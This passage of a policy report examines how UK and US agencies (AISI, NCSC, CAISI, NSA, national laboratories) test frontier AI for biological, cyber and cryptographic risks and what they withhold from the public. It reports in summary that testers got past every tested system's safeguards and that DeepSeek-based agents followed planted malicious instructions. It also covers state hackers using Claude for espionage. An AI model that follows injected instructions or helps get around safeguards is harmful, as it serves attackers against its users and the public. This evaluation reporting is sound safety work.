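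How much of this ability ordinary users can access depends on the developers' safeguards. AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, though doing so is getting harder. An expert got two systems, released six months apart, to answer requests about biological misuse. One took 10 minutes and the other more than seven hours. Beaumont (2025), then AISI's director, adds in *Our 2025 year in review* that biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses.

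### The trial by Hong and colleagues

Public research in this field was thin for a long time. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) judged that existing studies were often speculative, or limited in their methods and transparency. A small pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had volunteers with no laboratory experience attempt a common but complex task, some with ChatGPT and some with the internet alone.

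*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison on a much larger scale. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a real laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their only training was in safety and, before they were split into groups, in how to use AI models in general. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off.

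The tasks resembled the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials that did not combine into anything dangerous. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

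With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but there may be none.

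Experts also badly misjudged which steps of the trial would be hard. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, and the researchers' own planning figures were even higher. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. The other two core tasks were much harder than the experts and the pilot tests had suggested. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because video can show a technique rather than just describe it.

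This is a good reason to consult a laboratory like Dstl, which may have records of where people failed as well as opinions. It is also a warning about secret threat models, because cleared experts' untested estimates of a step's difficulty could be as wrong as the forecasters' were, and fewer people would be able to notice.

### How both results can hold

Low numbers alone are unlikely to explain the difference between AISI's large effect and the trial's null result. Only four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, about 19 would have finished, based on the internet group's success rate.

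The results differ because AISI measured how well people wrote protocols, while Hong and colleagues measured how well people carried out laboratory work. But that difference isn't a complete explanation. In the invented cyberattack earlier in this report, tripling the chance of success at one step tripled the chance that the whole attack would succeed. If writing a protocol were such a step, AISI's result should have appeared in the laboratory as well.

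It might not, for a few reasons. The internet group in the trial had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, which may have been enough to find workable instructions without AI. A protocol that would work for a trained scientist might also fail for a beginner, so a better document would help only people with the skill to follow it. The models also made mistakes that novices could not catch, and in the DNA task they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

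Many participants also didn't make full use of the models. AISI had found that models were good at diagnosing problems from photographs, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Better habits and easier tools could change that even if the models themselves don't improve. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their trial also didn't cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory, where AI might or might not help. Neither set of results covers any model released after October 2025, and newer ones may help more.

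Together, the two findings suggest that the danger depends on the user's existing skill. A model that writes good protocols could matter more to a trained biologist working outside their speciality than to a complete beginner, but neither experiment tested such biologists. Secret information could make the most difference to a threat model here, because an intelligence agency might know whether such people are trying to make weapons.

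### What a reader can check, and what AISI withholds

Hong and colleagues registered their design before the trial began, registered their statistical plan before they learned who had been in which group, and published their analysis code. This openness helps readers judge the study's possible weaknesses for themselves. After the trial, but before they knew the results by group, they cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. Four people in the internet group admitted occasionally using AI, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the study and had a representative on its advisory board.

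They can't do this with AISI's laboratory studies. AISI found that heavier users of AI did better. In the cell-growing task, Hong and colleagues found no clear link, though their estimate didn't rule out a fairly strong one. AISI doesn't report what its participants were doing, how many there were or how it measured their use of the model, so a reader can't tell whether the two findings conflict.

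The published material also has too little detail to show how far to trust the 4.7 figure. Pencharz and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether protocol scores predict help in a laboratory, and their petunia example shows that an AI grader can be too generous. If AISI used a similar grader on the non-experts' protocols, and it was equally generous to both groups, the comparison might still be valid. If it gave higher scores to the fluent, detailed prose that AI models produce, the figure would exaggerate the benefit.

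AISI says it withholds the details of high-risk tasks "to prevent misuse", and its charts label some of them only as anonymous tasks. This is sound, because an attacker could use a list of the tasks where AI models help most, with scores, to decide which model to use and for what. The petunia example is a sensible compromise, because it lets outsiders criticise the grading method without learning anything about weapons. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing how many people took part in a laboratory study or what share of them succeeded. Hong and colleagues published such figures after an advisory board that included virology and national security experts had weighed the risks and authorised publication.

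AISI says it hopes to release more of its laboratory results and aims to publish its trends report regularly. In July 2026 the government promised a second edition of the report within 12 months, and AISI had not listed it on its blog by 26 October. That day AISI posted two chemical and biological studies. One found that removing dangerous material from a protein model's training data was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. The other tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild restricted biological tools from limited published information. Both are about limiting access to dangerous abilities, so they reveal little about who AISI thinks the attackers are.

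### AI Now's objection

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, objected to the partnership when the government announced it. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, saw Dstl's involvement as a sign that the government was turning its attention to the use of advanced AI in defence. She warned that such systems can be hacked and leak sensitive training data, and that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could lead to official approval before they were ready. She wanted safety evaluations to be independent of industry partnerships.

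Khlaaf was mainly concerned about the armed forces using unsafe AI, rather than about secret threat models. The government's announcement had described the partnership's purpose as assessing the risks of frontier AI, and included chemical and biological weapons among its examples. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that AISI's work "won't change". By that description, Khlaaf was objecting to something the government had not said it would do. But so little about the partnership is public that outsiders can't confirm that Dstl's role has stayed within its stated purpose.

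Her point about independence is stronger. The same press release announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, whose models AISI tests. In its later factsheet, the government described AISI's testing as independent and stressed "close collaboration with developers", without explaining how it keeps the testing separate from the collaboration. AISI has no power to regulate, and The Star reports that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train their leading models. Ian Hogarth, its chair, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, which removed a personal conflict of interest, but AISI still relies on the companies' cooperation to test their models before release.

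## Cyber attack and encryption: what GCHQ contributes and what it withholds

Hackers break into computer networks every day, so GCHQ and its defensive arm, NCSC, can watch many of them, including some who have never used a chatbot. Biological attacks are so rare that even an intelligence agency has few attackers to study. The agencies publish some conclusions about hacking but little evidence. Late in 2026, AI companies published one set of findings about encryption and withheld another, which makes it possible to compare open and secret review of similar work.

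### What a developer's logs leave out

An AI company's usage logs record what people asked a model and how it answered, information a spy agency can't easily get. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude for most of the work in a spying campaign, with people stepping in only at a few decision points. But a company's logs cover only its own customers, so they have no record of someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer or who doesn't need AI.

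A threat model based on chat logs would have missed Volt Typhoon, another Chinese state-backed group. In February 2024 NCSC co-signed an advisory on the group's break-ins at American critical infrastructure. The hackers mostly used administrative tools already on their victims' computers, and they had stayed inside some networks for at least five years. The group also affects the baseline for judging what AI adds, because hackers who can do this without AI gain little from an AI model that explains hacking, though they might gain a lot from one that lets them attack many more targets at once.

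Agencies also learn what attackers want. NCSC describes North Korean hackers who raise money to get around sanctions, and criminals who attacked Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, with ransomware for financial gain. A criminal gang looks for victims who will pay, while a state may want quiet access it can use years later, so the same AI model could put different organisations at risk depending on who uses it. In October 2026, NSA, the FBI and others published an advisory on how hackers linked to the Chinese government combine automated and hands-on methods. Such advisories help defenders recognise an attack but rarely explain how the agencies learned about it.

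In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, from January 2024, NCSC used what it knows to sort attackers into three classes by skill. The top class contained highly capable states. The middle class contained other capable states, organised criminals and companies that sell hacking tools to governments, and the lowest contained novice criminals, hackers for hire and activists. NCSC expected the novices to gain most in social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access, partly because they started from a low base. It expected AI to give little help to anyone moving through a network after the first break-in.

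The same assessment judged that AI could write malware that evades security filters, but only if trained on good examples. It said there was a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had collections of malware large enough for this. A developer cannot find out how much malware a foreign agency holds, but the answer could determine which attackers the developer should include in its threat model.

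GCHQ also works with academics through the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024 with £8.22 million of initial funding. The laboratory brings together GCHQ, NCSC, Dstl, AISI and universities including Oxford and Queen's University Belfast to study AI's effects on national security. A laboratory like this could let cleared academics check parts of a secret threat model, although the government set this one up for research rather than review.

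### How secret assessment becomes a public judgement

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, combines classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. NCSC's analysts follow standards set by the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, an office that oversees intelligence assessment across the British government and gives analysts a fixed scale of words for probability.

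| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% or more |

The scale leaves gaps between its bands so that analysts don't have to argue over whether something is 35% or 36% likely. It is especially useful for a phrase like "realistic possibility", which sounds like "conceivable" but means nearly even odds.

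In its May 2025 assessment, NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of hacking operations more effective and efficient, according to its announcement, reproduced in Security On Screen's *UK critical systems at increased risk from ‘digital divide’*. It also expected a growing divide between organisations that could keep up with AI-enabled threats and those that couldn't. IT Pro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* lists the ways attackers were already using AI, including researching software flaws, scouting victims and developing malware. Startups Magazine reports that NCSC saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 unless their defences improved significantly.

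A reader can convert each of these judgements into a probability, but the probability is only useful if the event is clearly defined. NCSC does not define how much more vulnerable a critical system would have to become, so nobody will be able to say in 2028 whether the event with a 40% to 50% probability happened. Its judgement that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" before 2027 is much easier to test.

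Even then, one such attack wouldn't show that NCSC was wrong, because events with a 25% to 35% chance happen fairly often. A fair test would need about 20 separate "unlikely" judgements, of which about five to seven should come true. NCSC publishes too few clear forecasts on AI for outsiders to run that test, and GCHQ might be the only organisation to know that some of the attacks had happened.

Readers also can't tell which judgements depend on secret evidence. The "almost certainly" judgement about efficiency would probably stand without the intelligence, since plenty of public evidence supports it, but the one about advanced attackers might not. The published text doesn't show whether analysts disagreed, or how much any one weak source affected the result.

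### Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the open

AISI's cyber tests are easier to examine. In April 2026 it published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Some tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a hacker must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete a year earlier.

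AISI also had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. A full takeover took 32 steps, from first looking around the network to controlling all of it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

With only ten attempts, three successes are statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI acknowledged that its results therefore couldn't show whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

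In the hypothetical cyberattack earlier in this report, the chance of getting past the monitoring determined whether the AI model passed or failed the government's limit. AISI's simulation left out that step. NCSC may know how many British companies have unmonitored networks, and the government could use that figure to estimate how many real organisations the 30% success rate applies to. AISI's published results don't include such an estimate.

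*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but an unclear practical gain in its ability to find them. Finding a flaw means noticing that a program mishandles some input, and exploiting it means writing code that uses the mistake to take control. The gain in finding flaws is probably harder to measure, because finding many flaws can result from a better model or simply from searching more code for longer.

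If AI mostly helps attackers quickly exploit flaws that are already public, the danger is greatest for organisations that are slow to install updates. If it also helps them find new flaws, organisations that install every update are at risk as well. Epoch AI could make this point without a security clearance because AISI, Anthropic and others had published enough to argue about. Outsiders can't debate NSA's classified cyber benchmark in the same way. AISI's own access to models isn't guaranteed either, since it had no part in the tests of the later Mythos 5.1.

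### The lattice results and their reviewers

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. RSA, one of the oldest methods, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem and needs much shorter keys. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards meant to withstand one. The two main standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, are based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

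On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattices obtained with an unreleased Claude model. The most prominent was a new quantum attack on the kind of structured lattice that NIST's standards use. Two weeks earlier, the company had sent the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), published the same day as the results, found that the attack was far from breaking either standard.

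Anyone with the mathematical background can follow the panel's public reasoning. The number of operations the attack needs grows "quasi-polynomially" with the size *n* of each component of the lattice. In simplified form, it is *n* raised to the power *c* × log₂ *n*, where *c* is a constant if the number of components stays fixed. For *n* = 256, the size in NIST's standards, that comes to 2 to the power 64*c*. Doubling *n* to 512 gives 2 to the power 81*c*, so the exponent rises by only about a quarter, whereas it would double with an exponential attack. Making the components bigger therefore adds much less protection against this attack than cryptographers had thought.

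But NIST's standards reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping *n* at 256, so this weakness doesn't affect them directly. If the constant *c* were 1, the attack would take 2⁶⁴ operations, which would be alarming. But CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would be far too few for the smallest versions of the standards, which puts *c* above 15 in the simplified formula. Older attacks need far fewer operations than that, and they are already far beyond practical reach.

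Other experts reached similar conclusions. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits explained in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), the day after the release, that the results did not break lattice cryptography. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that NCSC had told organisations to keep to their existing timetables for switching to post-quantum methods. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. NIST gave no calculation, so its reassurance is useful mainly because the panel had already shown one.

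The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon, and even after open review it isn't clear whether an improved version would threaten the standards in practice. The panel recommends the highest security level that each application can support, and hybrids that combine methods based on different mathematics. It also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how hard the companies tried to break them, because a failed attack is only reassuring if others know how much effort went into it.

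### The discovery that nobody would describe

On 2 December, NSA and two other American cyber agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", but judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". NSA gave a stronger warning in a separate press release, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). It warned that the discoveries, combined with existing concerns about quantum computers, posed a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption immediately.

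The next day, Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, corrected the widespread assumption that this was about Anthropic's lattice papers. He told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected other algorithms already in use, but he would not name them or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He said questions about who had made it and why the details were secret were "for NSA" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

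Whitehouse's answer shows that NCSC knew enough to vouch for the finding but left the explanation to its American ally, NSA. A British bank asking whether its own systems were affected could get reassurance from NCSC but no details it could check. The prime minister's office also backed the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). That was not necessarily an independent check, because Britain may have been relying on the same American evidence.

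On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI explaining that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had told the American government. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, and still did not name the algorithms.

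Outsiders tried to infer the answer from the official advice. NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods and suggested larger versions of others, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, as a temporary measure. Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that the 256-bit elliptic curves common across the internet were probably broken or much weaker than thought. Valsorda maintains widely used cryptographic software and knows which recommendations were new. But the guidance does not call the listed methods broken, and none of them is currently approved for US national security systems, as Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds*.

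Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected several other clues, which conflicted. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one widely used elliptic curve was "broken", a word that cryptographers also use for weaknesses nobody can yet exploit. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Schneier's source and Joyce could both be right, but a company deciding which systems to replace first would have to decide which of them to act on.

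### Why withholding may be right

Researchers who find an ordinary software flaw usually tell the maker privately, wait for a fix, which often takes weeks, and then publish. When the weakness is in the mathematics of encryption, everyone has to replace the encryption method itself in browsers, bank systems, cars and industrial equipment. Some of that equipment will need new hardware. If Anthropic and OpenAI had published a working attack in December 2026, attackers could have started using it years before many of their targets could switch.

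Even a partial description of a weakness could help attackers, because researchers who know what kind of problem has the weakness, and roughly where it is, can put all their effort there. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, so switching to a new encryption method doesn't protect messages they have already copied.

How long secrecy can last is less certain. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could too. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If a foreign laboratory is only a few months behind, secrecy gives defenders those months, but many need years to move their systems. Months are still valuable if the most sensitive systems move first, as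 the American agencies asked.

Organisations' deadlines roughly indicate how seriously they take the problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. NCSC has kept its target of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, although Whitehouse stressed that it isn't optional. The two companies know exactly what they found, so their hurry is some evidence that the weakness is serious, but it doesn't prove that 2030 is too late, because a software company can replace its own systems much faster than a hospital or a power station can.

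### What users have to take on trust

Internet users can't check whether the weaknesses exist, which encryption methods they affect or how much computing power an attack would need. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit them, and said that the threat would remain "the domain of national security". That judgement concerns who the attackers are and what they can do, which is the kind of knowledge GCHQ exists to provide. But it also depends on the resources the attack requires, which independent cryptographers could estimate if they could see the attack method.

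Whitehouse added that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. This helps guard against eavesdroppers, but computers also rely on digital signatures to check that a software update or a website is genuine, and Valsorda thinks replacing those has become urgent too.

The public also has to trust the agencies' motives. GCHQ and NSA both protect their own countries' communications and try to read other countries', so a weakness in common encryption threatens the first job but helps with the second. Soghoian asks whether NSA had already found these flaws and kept them secret to use them. He has no evidence that it did, and Whitehouse described the discovery as new, which suggests that it had not, at least as far as NCSC knew. Only people with access to the classified records could find out.

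The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal software flaws that its agencies discover. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If he is right, the government could keep such an attack secret without going through the process, even though the decision would affect every bank and hospital. He wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to take part in the process.

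Withholding details also causes practical problems. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts said there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. A rushed replacement can cause failures, and an organisation that doesn't know which encryption method is weak may spend its first year replacing the wrong one. Naming the affected methods while keeping the attack secret would reduce that waste, but would also show rival researchers where to look. Those researchers may already have a fairly good idea, since Valsorda published his guess within hours of the NSA's guidance.

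### Did NSA ask AI companies to stop looking?

The companies had been talking to the government for months before the announcement. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so. The government asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

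Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused AI-powered cryptography research at NSA's request, according to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). One source said Anthropic's pause began in October. The lattice papers of 30 November came after that, but Anthropic could have done the work before the pause, or the pause might not have covered it.

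On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). That statement doesn't rule out a narrow request about code-breaking, which wouldn't necessarily slow AI in general. The joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI confirms that both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, but it doesn't mention a pause. The reports of a request are fairly credible because more than one news organisation has published them, but the outlets may share sources, and no company has confirmed the terms.

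NSA is also considering permanent rules, according to the sources in the Geo News story. The rules might require AI company staff to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and might let NSA see any significant code-breaking result first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the government is right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian told Reuters the effort would fail because foreign companies would continue the research.

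A first-look rule could warn defenders earlier and stop a company from publishing something dangerous by mistake. It would also let an agency that benefits from weak encryption decide which weaknesses the public hears about. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers risk having their own work classified so that they could no longer read it. Researchers who made a discovery could then have no legal way to see NSA's assessment of it, even though they may be among the people best able to find an error in that assessment.

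## The TRAINS Taskforce, the US national laboratories and the halt to public reports

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the US government's main contact with AI companies, but it has little classified knowledge of its own. NSA holds much of what the government knows about foreign hackers, and the Energy Department's national laboratories know how weapons work. In November 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, set up the TRAINS Taskforce to draw on their experts and facilities. CAISI also published some of its test results until June 2026, when the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing them.

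### Who joined the Taskforce

NIST listed four founding members besides the institute, which became chair. They were the Defense Department, including NSA; the Energy Department, with ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency, CISA; and the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Members agreed to lend expertise and equipment, help design new tests, and take part in joint risk assessments and red teaming. By May 2026 the Taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies, though NIST does not name the newer ones.

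NIST announced the Taskforce two weeks after Donald Trump won the presidential election. Defense One's *NIST sets up new task force on AI and national security* reported that the institute's future was in doubt because Trump planned to repeal the Biden order that led to its creation. Both the institute and the Taskforce survived the change of president.

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) announced its two representatives in December 2024 (PNNL, 2024). One leads its investment in generative AI and the other is an applied research psychologist. Psychology is relevant to weapons testing because uplift depends on how people use a model, and many participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues didn't make full use of theirs.

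### How the 2024 memorandum divided the testing

A month before the Taskforce began, a White House memorandum divided the testing of AI models between the institute and the agencies that hold classified information.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | US AI Safety Institute | NSA |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA | Energy Department, mainly through NNSA |
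| Chemical and biological weapons | US AI Safety Institute | Energy Department pilot project |
| AI systems acting on their own | US AI Safety Institute | None assigned |

The memorandum made the institute a go-between for other agencies and AI developers. Agencies had to send it their test results within 30 days, subject to the rules protecting classified information. If any agency decided that a model could seriously harm public safety, the institute was the main channel for telling the developer, so a company would deal with one civilian office instead of several secretive ones. But NSA could have a classified reason for its concern that the institute could not pass on.

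Classified testing for chemical and biological weapons was the least developed. The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to write a plan for it, and Homeland Security was to supply information about threats and help interpret the results. The plan also had to ensure that nobody could mistake a test for an attempt to develop a weapon, which is difficult because the surest way to check whether a model's instructions work is to follow them.

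The national laboratories were to provide much of the equipment and staff. The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) described the department's task as leading the nuclear work and supplying "expertise, infrastructure, and facilities" for testing. More than half of the department's 17 national laboratories joined the Taskforce.

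### What the June 2026 memorandum changed

On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced the 2024 memorandum and rescinded its associated guidance. The White House's new *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mostly covers how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should buy and use AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called the old memorandum outdated and said it had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates".

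The new memorandum gives tasks to NSA, the Director of National Intelligence and the secretaries of war (formerly defense) and energy. It never mentions the Commerce Department, NIST, CAISI or the Taskforce. The other agencies no longer have an explicit duty to send CAISI their results within 30 days, and CAISI no longer has a presidential instruction to act as the channel to developers. It kept a similar role because Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had designated it as industry's main contact for testing commercial AI. But Lutnick has no authority over NSA or the Energy Department, so he cannot make them share what they find.

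Companies may also have less need of CAISI as a go-between. The memorandum gave the security agencies 120 days to develop partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include sharing threat intelligence and joint red teaming, so a company could get some of what the Taskforce had arranged through CAISI directly from NSA. NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had until early October to submit standard testing methods for national security AI, to be published only "where appropriate".

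None of this abolished the Taskforce, and its members can still cooperate if they want to. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, which might give CAISI a role that the public text does not.

### A joint evaluation, from access to feedback

An evaluation starts with a voluntary agreement. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after a model's release. CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's policies.

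The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses a request, testers learn that the refusal works but not what the model could have done. A determined attacker might get past the refusal, as AISI did with every system it tested, or steal the model and remove its safeguards. Testing without safeguards therefore gives a better estimate of the worst case, though it exaggerates the help an ordinary user would get.

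Evaluators from other agencies may join in, and they regularly give feedback through the Taskforce. This could bring knowledge of adversaries into the test. An NSA analyst, for instance, might point out that a test concentrates on a step real hackers already find easy. NIST gives no example of the Taskforce's advice changing a test, so it isn't clear how often this happens.

The agreements allow some of the work to take place in classified environments, and NNSA had already tested Claude in a top-secret one. The permission doesn't show that such environments were used, however, and NIST does not disclose how many evaluations involved classified information or which agencies took part.

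CAISI shares information with the developer, which can choose whether to improve the model. The developer may learn more than the public, but how much more depends on how much of the finding is classified.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Few have public results, and NIST doesn't say how many. The published results include a joint test with CAISI's British counterpart of an unreleased model, and evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. National security is one possible reason for keeping the others private. Another is commercial secrecy, because competitors could learn from a report on an unreleased model what a company is about to sell.

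Developers' own safety reports have not consistently filled this gap. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that Britain's AISI had discovered, but none from CAISI. CAISI may have found weaknesses that the companies left out, or it may have been looking for something else. Outsiders can therefore judge only a little of what AISI contributed to those models, and almost nothing of what CAISI did.

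### What the national laboratories can test

Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, also does biological research. In July 2024, Los Alamos and OpenAI announced a plan to test whether GPT-4o could help experts and novices with ordinary laboratory work, such as putting new genetic material into cells, growing the cells and separating them in a centrifuge. GPT-4o could process images and speech, so a participant could show it a failed experiment and ask what had gone wrong, which is a kind of help that written tests don't measure.

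Los Alamos researchers later ran the small ChatGPT pilot mentioned earlier. The volunteers, who were laboratory employees, tried to make harmless bacteria produce a chosen peptide, a short chain of the building blocks of proteins. The pilot was useful mainly for learning how to run such a study.

PNNL's published work with Anthropic was about defence and was not a Taskforce evaluation. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes how PNNL researchers used Claude to imitate cyberattacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. Defenders run such imitations to learn which attacks their systems miss, then repeat them after making changes. The researchers built software that let Claude turn plain English instructions into a chain of actions on the plant's network.

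PNNL estimated that Claude cut the time needed to reconstruct an attack from several weeks to three hours. If "several weeks" means at least two 40-hour weeks of work, that is at least about 27 times faster. The estimate does not come from a timed comparison with a human team, and it may leave out the time the researchers spent building the software. In one run, a tool they had given Claude for bypassing a Windows security feature failed, and Claude switched to another known method without being told to.

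In a threat model, a speed-up like this would mainly increase the number of attempts. A group that needs three hours to prepare an attack can try far more often than one that needs weeks, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. PNNL's researchers had permission to be on the network and knew the plant well, so real attackers would probably gain less. But the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 in summer 2025, and newer models are much better at hacking.

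An AI company would struggle to run this experiment alone, because few have a realistic simulation of a water plant to attack. PNNL runs one for CISA. The experiment depended more on the laboratory's equipment and practical knowledge than on its secrets, which is probably one reason Anthropic could publish the result.

### Reports that outsiders could dispute

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's models, published in September 2025, found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from the user's task. When testers used a common trick to bypass safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

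Eric Hartford, a developer of open AI models, objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or stolen data, and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a security threat. He had a point, since a model can be easy to misuse without containing spyware. But planted instructions are a risk to a business that lets an AI agent read its email, whether or not the model's developer meant any harm. Readers could weigh the two positions because CAISI had published what it measured.

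NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covered a Moonshot AI model released in November 2025. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though behind the leading American ones. Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026. CAISI and AISI tested its hacking ability together and published their findings within a week in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

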